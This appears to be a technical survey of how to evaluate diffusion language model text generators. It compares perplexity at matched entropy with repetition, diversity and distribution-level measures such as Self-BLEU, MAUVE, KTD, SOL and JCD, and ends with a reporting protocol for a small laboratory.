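Perplexity falls by about 27% when entropy drops by 0.1 nats from its value at a temperature of 1, by 57% when it drops by 0.3 and by 78% when it drops by 0.6. These figures are interpolated between the table's rows.

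These cuts are larger than the decomposition of the score predicts. If the KL divergence is fixed, lowering entropy by 0.1 nats per token should cut perplexity by 10%, and lowering it by 0.3 should cut it by 26%. But that prediction is for joint entropy, and the table shows unigram entropy, which may fall at a different rate. Temperature also changes how closely the text matches the grader's predictions. The effect is weaker at lower entropies. Going from 5.67 to 5.50 cuts perplexity by 41%, while the slightly larger drop from 5.11 to 4.88 cuts it by 30%.

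### Comparing curves

Pynadath and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves, which they call generative frontiers:

1. Fix the number of sampling steps and generate texts at a series of temperatures. For *CANDI*, they used 13 temperatures from 0.7 to 1.0, with 128 texts at each.
2. Plot each temperature as a point, with unigram entropy on the horizontal axis and generative perplexity on the vertical axis. Join the points for each generator.
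3. Compare the curves at the same entropy, where lower perplexity is better, or at the same perplexity, where higher entropy is better.

The decomposition implies that if two generators have the same perplexity, the one with more joint entropy has the smaller KL divergence from the grader. If their perplexities differ, the comparison is clear only when one generator has both lower perplexity and higher entropy, which is unusual.

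Take two made-up generators, A and B:

| Temperature | A's entropy | A's perplexity | B's entropy | B's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.60 | 90 | 5.45 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 5.45 | 60 | 5.30 | 47 |
| 0.90 | 5.30 | 42 | 5.15 | 35 |

B has the lower perplexity at every temperature. But at an entropy of 5.45, A's perplexity is 60 and B's is 66, and at 5.30, A's is 42 and B's is 47. If the curves don't cross between these points, A is the better generator by this method from 5.30 to 5.45, the range that both cover.

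The table doesn't show which generator is better at entropies below 5.30. If A had a perplexity of 37 at an entropy of 5.15, B's 35 would be lower and the curves would cross. Which generator is better would then depend on how varied the text should be.

The curves of real models do cross. Duo has the lowest perplexity of the three models at the entropy of human text, but CANDI has the highest entropy at the perplexity of human text, which Pynadath and colleagues put at 17.5. Comparing models at the entropy of human text is probably more useful, because small diffusion models may reach such low perplexities only by producing much less varied text than people do. In the temperature table above, MDLM's entropy has already fallen to 4.88 at a perplexity of 20.3.

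Matching entropy can also change the conclusion drawn from a published result. Amin and colleagues trained MDLM for 915,000 steps and saved an early version after 20,800. With eight sampling steps and a temperature of 1, the longer-trained version did worse, with a perplexity of 796 against 606. They report that such reversals disappear with sharper sampling, which favours likelier tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 0.85, the longer-trained version was slightly ahead, at 141 against 144, but its entropy was lower, at 5.03 against 5.17. Interpolating to an entropy of 5.17 gives the longer-trained version a perplexity of about 177, so the early version still does better at matched entropy.

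Matching entropy removes only one source of disagreement between papers. For MDLM at 128 steps, the temperature table implies a perplexity of about 60 at an entropy of 5.43 and 65 at 5.46. The blog post gives 60.6 at 5.43, and Sakurai and colleagues measured 65.4 at 5.46, so the three studies agree closely. For Duo, the blog post gives 57.3 at 5.43, while Sakurai and colleagues measured 94.4 at 5.45 and ranked it last of the three models. An entropy gap of 0.02 nats can't explain that difference, so the two studies must have used Duo differently, perhaps with a different trained version or sampling settings.

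### Does unigram entropy rank generators as joint entropy would?

The argument for comparing curves concerns joint entropy, which nobody can measure for long texts, but the curves plot unigram entropy. Pynadath and colleagues therefore assume that the two rank generators in the same order. They treat unigram entropy as roughly equal to position-wise entropy, which sets an upper limit on joint entropy. For texts of n tokens,

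joint entropy ≤ n × position-wise entropy ≈ n × unigram entropy

From this they conclude that a smaller unigram entropy requires a smaller joint entropy, and that a larger one allows a larger joint entropy. The second claim is right, but the first doesn't follow. The inequality sets only an upper limit on joint entropy, and a generator with a lower limit can still have a higher joint entropy than one with a higher limit.

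The ceiling is also too high to show which of two real generators has the higher joint entropy. For a text of 1,024 tokens with a unigram entropy of 5.43 nats, the ceiling is about 5,560 nats. Human text has an average loss of roughly 2,900 nats under GPT-2 Large, and a source's entropy can't exceed its average loss under any grader, so the joint entropy of human text is at most about half the ceiling. Lowering unigram entropy by 0.3 nats lowers the ceiling to about 5,250. A generator with this lower ceiling could still have the higher joint entropy, for example 2,900 nats compared with 2,500.

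Unigram entropy can also be a poor stand-in for position-wise entropy. If a generator always writes the same varied text, its unigram entropy is normal but its position-wise entropy is zero. Conversely, if a generator fills each text with one randomly chosen token, each text has zero unigram entropy. That would put the ceiling on joint entropy at zero, but the joint entropy is above zero.

The assumption is more plausible when comparing one model at nearby temperatures, since a lower temperature narrows each choice and probably reduces both entropies. It is less plausible when comparing models of different designs. CoBit-M had a unigram entropy of 5.39, close to the human value, even though its texts overlapped far too much in Franca and Tong's tests.

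Better scores on both perplexity and entropy can still be misleading. Franca and Tong's Mirror sampler copies random tokens and produces unreadable text, but it had slightly lower perplexity and higher entropy than FMLM, a trained diffusion model. The method would therefore rank Mirror closer to the grader, and that ranking could be correct, since FMLM's joint entropy is unknown.

Pynadath and colleagues accept that unigram entropy may not be the best approximation of joint entropy. They need it only to rank the generators correctly, and they note that a better estimate could replace it on the same plots.

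### Why sharper sampling can improve text

Some of the entropy in a diffusion model's output is noise. When MDLM reveals several tokens in one step, it draws each independently. If it fills in a two-word city name in one step, it can write "New" followed by "Angeles", even if its prediction for each position is perfect.

Amin and colleagues show the effect with a text of two bits that should agree 70% of the time. A perfect model reveals them over two steps. Half the time it reveals both in the same step, and they agree only by chance, 50% of the time. Otherwise it reveals one first and uses it to predict the other, and they agree 70% of the time. Overall they agree in 60% of texts:

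(0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6

Lowering the temperature to about 0.39 raises the agreement in the second case to 90%, so the average of the two cases, 50% and 90%, is the correct 70%. The joint entropy falls from 1.37 nats to the correct 1.30. Lower entropy brings the output closer to the target here, although each individual prediction becomes less accurate.

A temperature of 1 is provably almost never the best choice for a perfect model that reveals tokens in parallel. The proof doesn't show whether the best temperature is higher or lower, but it was lower in 279 of 280 small random examples.

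### Testing variety with GroupEval

Amin and colleagues tested this on the public version of MDLM without retraining it. They compared the standard sampler with the sharper one that combines a temperature of 0.9 with 32-bit random numbers. The sharper sampler lowered unigram entropy by 0.44 to 0.62 nats.

They built GroupEval to find out whether the texts had become less varied, and used it to compare MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, the model trained to write in fewer steps. The judge, gpt-oss-120b by default, gives each text in a group of eight 0 to 2 points each for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from faults such as loops. A program rescales the total to a quality score from 0 to 10. Empty or unreadable texts get 0.

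The judge also sorts the usable texts by content. Texts with different topics, purposes, genres or structures count as different kinds. Paraphrases count as the same kind, and so do texts that fill one template with different names. If V of the eight texts are usable,

variety = 10 × (V / 8) × (entropy of the kinds / log 8)

Here the entropy comes from the share of usable texts in each kind.

| Group of eight texts | Variety score |
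|---|---|
| Eight different kinds | 10 |
| Two kinds, four texts each | 3.33 |
| Four different kinds and four unusable texts | 3.33 |
| Seven texts of one kind and one of another | 1.81 |
| All of one kind | 0 |

A generator with only two texts can't score above 3.33. The researchers generated 128 texts per setting and grouped them in two ways, so the judge read each text twice.

| Steps | Unigram entropy | Quality | Variety |
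|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Both scores rose at all four step counts. Variety rose partly because fewer texts were unusable. At 16 steps, the share of unusable texts fell from 13.3% to 6.6%. But the usable texts also became more varied, going from the equivalent of 4.73 equally common kinds per group to 5.74.

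Choosing the sampler whose entropy is closer to the human mean of 5.43 would have meant using the sharper sampler at 16 and 64 steps and the standard one at 256 and 1,024. The judge rated the sharper sampler higher at all four step counts, but only the quality gain at 256 steps was too large to be easily explained by chance.

Four other language models judged the same groups and also found a gain in quality, but they agreed less about variety. Across all five judges, variety rose in 16 of 20 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions came from Gemma. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the maximum score to at least 65% of the groups in every setting, which left little room to detect a difference. The rank correlations between judges were 0.90 to 0.95 for quality and 0.48 to 0.90 for variety. The result for quality is therefore more reliable, though none of the judges was human.

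The benefit doesn't extend to every setting. With only four steps, two judges rated the sharper sampler's texts lower in quality, two rated them higher, and one scored every text zero. The default judge rated more than half of each sampler's texts unusable.

It also doesn't extend to every model. The same sharpening roughly halved the perplexity of DiDi-Instruct and lowered its entropy by about 0.3 nats. Scores from the three judges that evaluated it showed no consistent gain in quality, and Luna preferred the standard sampler at all four of the larger step counts. The judges' variety scores also differed widely. For the standard sampler's texts at 16 steps, the default judge gave 2.45 and Luna gave 8.43.

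### Gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 nats

An entropy difference of 0.1 nats can account for a perplexity difference of about a quarter. At 128 steps, Amin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 86.2 for Duo and 117.7 for MDLM, with entropies of 5.57 and 5.66. If MDLM's perplexity changes with entropy as in the temperature table, lowering its entropy to Duo's level would bring its perplexity to about 89 and remove nearly all of Duo's lead. Each figure comes from only 40 texts, so part of the entropy difference could be due to chance. An entropy difference this small is not evidence that one generator writes a wider range of texts than the other.

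When entropy differs by 0.3 nats, even a twofold difference in perplexity may come from sampling settings. In the same test, DiDi-Instruct had a perplexity of 34.5 and an entropy of 5.35, and MDLM's perplexity was 3.4 times as high. At a temperature of 0.9, MDLM's entropy fell to 5.33, nearly equal to DiDi-Instruct's, and its perplexity fell to 43.7, about 1.3 times as high. The 43.7 was measured with a different grader, the smallest GPT-2, but MDLM's perplexity at the standard setting was similar under both graders (120.2 and 117.7). The remaining difference could reflect a better model or the repeated passages in DiDi-Instruct's output.

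At 1,024 steps, sharper sampling lowered MDLM's entropy by about 0.6 nats, from 5.63 to 5.01, and cut its perplexity about fivefold, from 107.1 to 21.8. The better ratings at the sharper setting show that a gap this large doesn't prove collapse. But the starting point matters, because a generator 0.6 nats below the human mean would have an entropy of 4.83. Its output would be much less varied than most human texts and would need checking for loops and a narrow vocabulary.

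## Which measures catch what unigram entropy misses?

Counting repeated sequences or compressing a text reveals passages that repeat inside it, and Self-BLEU reveals copying between texts. Measures that compare a generator's whole output with human writing can detect both kinds of repetition, as well as kinds of text the generator fails to produce. All of these measures can give misleading scores, and those that use human text often rank generators differently, mostly because they turn texts into numbers in different ways.

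### Distinct-n

Distinct-n is the number of different n-token sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-token sequences. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula for the share of sequences that are repeats, so REP-4 is 1 minus distinct-4.

| Text | Distinct-1 | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the rug | 0.50 | 0.78 |
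| rug the on cat sat the mat on the the cat sat | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Both texts contain the same words the same number of times, so their unigram entropy is the same. The readable text has nine four-word sequences, but only seven are distinct, because "the cat sat on" and "cat sat on the" each occur twice.

Distinct-4 detects long copied passages. A text from Mirror, the sampler that copies the first half of a text into the second, scores about 0.50, and one from Periodic-400, which repeats a list of 400 tokens, scores 0.39. Shuffled words score close to 1, so a high value doesn't show that a text makes sense. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that researchers rarely use diversity scores alone, because greater diversity can mean lower quality.

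Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) joined 500 human news articles into one string and added up the distinct-1, distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 scores, for a highest possible total of 4. The full articles scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04. To avoid this problem, *SPA* (2026), which measures the diversity of machine-written rewrites, cuts every text to 100 words.

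### Compression

Programs such as gzip shrink a file by replacing repeated passages with short instructions to copy earlier text. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, give the costs for one method of this kind:

new token: log₂(vocabulary size) + 1 bits

copy of L tokens from D tokens back: log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits

With GPT-2's vocabulary, encoding a new token takes 16.6 bits. Encoding the second half of a Mirror text as a copy takes 19 bits, compared with about 8,500 bits as 512 new tokens.

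The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so more repetition gives a higher ratio. Some papers, including *SPA*, use the inverse, so lower values mean more redundancy.

Like distinct-4, compression doesn't distinguish good writing from noise, which hardly compresses. It can also miss copies that are far apart, because gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or about seven texts of 1,024 tokens. If a collection repeats its texts at longer intervals, compressing them as one file won't detect the repetition.

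*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* also compressed the sequence of part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, instead of the words. In summaries of news articles, this version showed more differences between human and model writing than any other score. It can detect sentence patterns that recur with different words.

### Self-BLEU

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu et al., 2018) introduced Self-BLEU to detect generators that write only a few kinds of text. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in one text also occur in others. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of each generated text against all the rest, so a higher value means less variety.

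Take three texts and, to keep it simple, count only two-word sequences:

- the cat sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the rug
- a dog ran in the park

The two cat texts share four of their five sequences, an overlap of 0.8, and neither shares any with the dog text. Scoring each text against all the others gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so Self-BLEU, the average, is 0.53. Franca and Tong instead average over the three pairs of texts, which score 0.8, 0 and 0, and get 0.27. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and the difference grows with the size of the collection.

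The choice of version also affects what Self-BLEU can detect. Suppose a collection of 512 texts contains eight copies each of 64 human texts. Every text has an exact copy among the rest, so the original Self-BLEU is 1. But only 1.4% of pairs are identical. If different human texts have an average overlap of 0.050, as Franca and Tong measured, the pairwise version rises only from 0.050 to 0.063.

Self-BLEU can't detect repetition within a text because it measures overlap between texts. Mirror scores 0.053 on the pairwise version, almost the same as human writing. A score below the human one isn't a sign of quality, since texts full of unrelated words overlap very little.

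A model can score high for resemblance to human text while producing less varied text. Of the six models Zhu and colleagues compared, LeakGAN shared the most word sequences with unseen human captions. It also had the highest Self-BLEU, at 0.848 for sequences of up to four words, compared with 0.583 for a model trained by ordinary next-word prediction.

### Words across a whole collection

A check that needs less computation uses only entropy. Jiang and colleagues pool the tokens of all texts, compute the entropy of the pool, and subtract the average unigram entropy within the texts. For texts of equal length, the difference is zero if each token appears the same number of times in every text. The difference was 2.08 nats for human text, 0.21 for 1,024 versions of one article with different names and numbers, and 0 for exact copies.

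This check also detects copies that start at different points in a repeated list, which position-wise entropy misses because it compares the tokens at each position across texts. But with K different texts the result can reach log K, so eight texts with no words in common would match the human value.

Counting different words reveals a narrow vocabulary that unigram entropy hides. Jiang and colleagues compared samples of 705,115 words from each source:

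| Source | Average unigram entropy | Different word forms |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 5.44 | 42,590 |
| LangFlow | 5.25 | 41,763 |
| MDLM | 5.28 | 27,687 |
| ELF | 4.74 | 17,034 |

Each MDLM text is about as varied as a LangFlow text, but MDLM's texts together use a third fewer distinct words, partly because they contain fewer names. Proper nouns made up 6.4% of MDLM's words, compared with 10.9% in human text.

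### MAUVE

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. It works as follows:

1. Run every text through GPT-2 Large and keep the model's internal vector at the last token.
2. Sort all the vectors, human and generated together, into clusters of similar ones.
3. Compute the share of human texts and the share of generated texts in each cluster.
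4. Mix the two sets of shares in varying proportions, measure the KL divergence from each set to the mixture, and turn the resulting curve into one number.

If a generator always writes the same text, all its vectors fall into one cluster, and MAUVE is close to 0. MAUVE also drops when a generator omits kinds of text that people write, if those kinds form their own clusters.

MAUVE is much worse at detecting local damage. Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in the middle of 128-token human texts with tokens from other texts. MAUVE barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.958, but generative perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2. Rearranging each text in blocks of 32 tokens gave a similar result. Perplexity is therefore still useful for detecting garbled text.

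The score also depends on the settings. With more clusters, MAUVE falls even for human text, and it falls far more for copied text:

| Number of clusters | Human texts | 64 human texts, eight copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.995 | 0.680 |
| 32 | 0.984 | 0.204 |
| 64 | 0.931 | 0.018 |

Small samples inflate MAUVE scores. Every generator that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and Duo, a diffusion model, fell from fourth place to eighth on OpenWebText as the sample grew. They also ran MAUVE on only the first 512 tokens of each text, so it can't detect a passage that starts again after 511 tokens.

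### Energy distance and Kernel Text Discrepancy

Energy distance describes each text by a list of numbers and compares average distances between the lists:

energy distance = 2 × (human to generated) − (human to human) − (generated to generated)

The energy distance is zero when the two collections have the same distribution of these numbers. Suppose half of all human articles name one person and half name five, while every generated article names three. The averages are equal, but a human article always differs from a generated one by 2, two random human articles differ by 2 on average, and generated articles don't differ at all. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 2 − 2 − 0 = 2.

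Franca and Tong use hand-made features that describe the names in a text and how the text connects its ideas, so their measure misses anything these features leave out.

Kernel Text Discrepancy, or KTD, uses similarity instead of distance. Jiang and colleagues describe each text by GPT-2 Large's internal vectors at all its tokens, with extra weight on the last. They give each pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1, and compute

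KTD = (human to human) + (generated to generated) − 2 × (human to generated)

where each term is an average similarity. They tested KTD and MAUVE on 1,024 texts of each kind:

| Collection | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered human texts | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage, copied 1,024 times | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with different names and numbers | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| A different passage repeated within each text | 0.052 | 0.246 |
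| Unrelated, easily predicted passages stitched together | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| A mixture of repeated and randomly stitched texts | 0.639 | 0.029 |

Both measures detect all five faults, each of which improves generative perplexity. They disagree about which of the last two collections is worse.

KTD is not very sensitive to faults that affect few texts. If a share ε of otherwise human texts has a fault, KTD is ε² times its value for a collection in which every text has it. For example, KTD is 1.02 when every text is a copy of the same passage, but only about 0.1² × 1.02, or 0.01, when one text in ten is. That is lower, and so better, than the 0.017 that Jiang and colleagues measured for an ordinary autoregressive model. A search for duplicates would easily find the copies.

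### SOL

Kornhardt and colleagues also use a model's internal vectors at every token. To compute SOL, they pick a random direction, reduce each vector to its position along that direction, and sort the positions within each text. They then use a random weighting to turn each text's sorted list into one number. They sort these numbers separately for the human and generated texts and measure the gap between the two lists. SOL is the average gap over many random choices of direction and weighting, and lower is better. They prove that SOL is zero only for identical collections of texts, as long as the model gives different texts different vectors.

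One test started with a mixture of world and sports news. Removing sports articles raised SOL, and so did adding articles on two other subjects.

Two finite samples of human text still differ a little. With 5,000 texts in each sample, SOL was 2.1 for human text, 22.2 for an autoregressive model and 36.4 for MDLM.

Kornhardt and colleagues also compared SOL and MAUVE with existing human rankings of eight GPT-2 generators. When both measures used GPT-2 Large, the rank correlation for how human the texts seemed was 0.88 for SOL and 0.86 for MAUVE. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight can produce that 0.02 difference. SOL's advantage was larger with Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a text in both directions, at 0.95 against 0.88. The two measures tied on how interesting the texts were.

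### Jeffreys coding divergence

Franca and Tong's own measure, Jeffreys coding divergence (JCD), needs no language model. They fit one compressor to 512 human texts and another to 512 generated texts, then freeze both and compress new texts with each. JCD is the average of two penalties, in bits per byte:

- Coverage penalty: the extra bits needed to compress human text with the compressor fitted to generated text. It is high when the generator leaves out things that people write.
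- Fidelity penalty: the extra bits needed to compress generated text with the compressor fitted to human text. It is high when the generator writes things that people don't.

Plaid's two penalties were nearly balanced, at 0.085 and 0.075. ELF-M's were 0.181 for coverage and only 0.050 for fidelity, so its text looks like human text locally but covers less of the variety found in human text.

The compressor predicts each bit from at most the previous 2.5 bytes, or two to three letters. JCD therefore measures spelling and short word patterns, so a text that contradicts itself or changes subject can score perfectly.

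### Twelve trained generators and four samplers

Franca and Tong scored 1,024 texts from each of 12 trained generators and each of their own four training-free samplers, which write unreadable text from token and phrase counts. They compared these texts with human text using MAUVE, energy distance, JCD and three other measures. The first of these three compares the average and spread of GPT-2 Large's vectors, the second compares how the texts would change GPT-2's weights in training, and the third compares sequences of three to five characters. The last column averages each generator's rank on all six measures. RePlaid is a 2026 successor to Plaid.

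| Source | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | Energy distance | JCD | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 0.047 | 0.925 | 0.41 | 0.113 | 2.6 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 0.048 | 0.871 | 0.39 | 0.136 | 2.8 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.051 | 0.896 | 0.43 | 0.080 | 4.0 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.044 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.117 | 5.1 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 0.049 | 0.818 | 0.21 | 0.179 | 5.2 |
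| ELF-M | 22.0 | 0.077 | 0.862 | 0.86 | 0.115 | 5.7 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.545 | 0.307 | 2.39 | 0.456 | 12.0 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 11.19 | 0.479 | 13.2 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 0.276 | 0.010 | 8.67 | 0.884 | 13.5 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 28.60 | 3.972 | 15.1 |
| Top-k | 99.9 | 0.144 | 0.004 | 84.27 | 4.783 | 15.6 |

All four samplers have a MAUVE of at most 0.010. CoBit-M's high Self-BLEU explains why it ranks last of the trained generators despite having the best perplexity. RePlaid comes second on average rank with a perplexity of 70.6.

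Some comparisons with human text don't clearly show that the samplers' output is poor. Mirror's JCD is only slightly worse than CoBit-M's. Mirror also beats CoBit-M on two of the three measures left out of the table, one using GPT-2 Large's vectors and the other using character sequences.

Energy distance also exposes the effect of extra sampling steps on CoBit-M and the smaller ELF-B. It kept growing as their perplexity improved.

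### What judges add and what they miss

Franca and Tong also had four language models compare pairs of full texts from different sources, showing each pair in both orders because judges can favour the text they read first. They then turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win against a stronger opponent counts for more.

Three of the four judges rated every training-free sampler below every trained generator. The exception, MiniMax-M3, gave no winner in 93% of comparisons, usually because it rated both texts bad. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave no winner in 22% and separated the generators best.

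Franca and Tong checked the judges by having nine people compare 35-word openings from the 12 trained generators and from human text. Removing four flagged answers left 300 comparisons, with 41 to 49 per source. The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with Nemotron's, and both sets of ratings had Plaid and ELF-M as the top two generators.

The human study can only separate the sources into broad groups. ELF-M led Plaid by 34 points, barely more than the 32 points by which a single comparison changes the gap between two equally rated sources. People also rated both generators above human text, which came third. A 35-word opening can show whether sentences are fluent, but it gives little evidence of whether the whole article is coherent.

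Like perplexity, these ratings miss copying between texts, because the judge sees only one text from each generator at a time. That is how CoBit-M came third with Nemotron. GroupEval avoids the problem by showing the judge eight texts from one generator together.

Perplexity tracks judges' ratings more closely than the samplers' results might suggest. Among the 12 trained generators, the rank correlation between perplexity and Nemotron's ratings was 0.90. So when no generator is deliberately broken, text with low perplexity does tend to read well, though it isn't necessarily varied.

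### Why the rankings disagree

The measures that use human text all score the samplers poorly, but they rank different trained generators first. Plaid scores best on JCD, LangFlow on energy distance, and the autoregressive model on MAUVE.

Franca and Tong found that rankings of text generators depended more on the encoder, the model that turns texts into vectors, than on how the vectors were compared. They combined five encoders with four ways of comparing vectors, including MAUVE and energy distance. With the encoder fixed, the four comparisons ranked 16 generators almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the encoder moved one generator, ELF-M, from second place to ninth.

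Even with the same encoder, a measure's score depends on which vectors it uses. Jiang and colleagues selected the quarter of human texts that were most predictable under GPT-2 Large. These texts had a MAUVE score of 0.958 with the last token's vector and 0.881 with the average over all tokens, compared with about 0.98 for unselected texts either way. The last-token version gives little weight to the beginning and middle of a text. Averaging fixes that, but the score can fall too sharply. In Kornhardt and colleagues' tests, the averaged version's score was already close to zero when 10% of the tokens were meaningless insertions, so it couldn't separate moderate damage from severe.

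Some disagreements probably come from differences in the generators. For MDLM at 1,024 steps, Franca and Tong report a perplexity of 110.5, an entropy of 5.64 and a MAUVE of 0.827, while Jiang and colleagues report a perplexity of 42.3, an entropy of 5.28 and a MAUVE of 0.640. The precision of the random numbers may explain the gap. Amin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 107.1 and an entropy of 5.63 with 64-bit numbers, close to Franca and Tong's results, and 42.5 and 5.33 with 32-bit numbers, close to those of Jiang and colleagues. If precision is the cause, the two benchmarks scored different generators that were both called MDLM.

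### A reporting protocol for a small laboratory

Suppose a small laboratory has trained a diffusion model on OpenWebText and wants to compare it with MDLM. Combining the recommendations above, it could proceed as follows:

1. Record the checkpoint, number of steps, temperature and numerical precision of both generators. Generate 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens from each, and keep duplicates and broken outputs.
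2. Draw two separate sets of 1,024 held-out human texts and prepare them in the same way. Use one as the reference, and score the other as if a generator had written it.
3. Compute the numbers in the table below for both generators and for the second human set.
4. Repeat the generation with three random seeds and report the spread.
5. Run the same code on Mirror, on Periodic-400 and on one human text copied 1,024 times. Each should fail at least one check clearly.

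The second set of human texts matters because comparing a reference set with itself gives a perfect score. Franca and Tong list a MAUVE of 1.000 for human text, but fresh human texts scored 0.962 in Jiang and colleagues' test.

| What to compute | Human baseline | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity under GPT-2 Large | 15 to 17 | Garbled text if far above, copying if far below |
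| Unigram entropy | 5.4 to 5.5 | Short loops and few distinct words within a text |
| Share of texts with a REP-4 above the reference set's 95th percentile | About 5% | Repeated phrases and passages within a text |
| Rate of exact and near duplicates | Second human set | A small stock of texts |
| Pairwise Self-BLEU | 0.050 | Different texts that share much of their wording |
| Position-wise entropy | Second human set | One fixed text or template |
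| Pooled entropy minus unigram entropy | About 2.1 | The same words in every text, including shifted copies |
| MAUVE on full texts, about 100 clusters | About 0.96 | Missing kinds of text |
| JCD, both penalties | Second human set | Unusual spelling and word patterns, or too little local variety |
| Judge ratings of groups of eight texts | Second human set | Incoherence and contradictions |

MAUVE uses GPT-2's vectors and JCD uses raw bytes, so they complement each other. KTD would add a second measure that depends on GPT-2. Perplexity should be compared at matched entropy, with each generator run at several temperatures.

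A small sample can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one text in 1,000 has a 36% chance of being absent from 1,024 texts, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 5,000. Kornhardt and colleagues recommend 5,000 texts for SOL, which is worth adding if a laboratory has the resources to generate that many. On one consumer graphics card, they computed the vectors in 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with Dream.

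Suppose the laboratory gets these made-up results:

| | New model | MDLM | Second human set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity | 26 | 58 | 15 |
| Unigram entropy | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.44 |
| Texts over the REP-4 limit | 62% | 9% | 5% |
| Pairwise Self-BLEU | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MAUVE | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Most of the new model's texts repeat phrases more than human writing does, which lowers their perplexity, and their MAUVE score is further from that of human text than MDLM's is. Judging by Self-BLEU, the texts don't appear to copy one another. With perplexity and entropy alone, the new model would seem far better. Before claiming an improvement, the laboratory should compare perplexity only among texts within the repetition limit and report the share of each generator's output that exceeds it.
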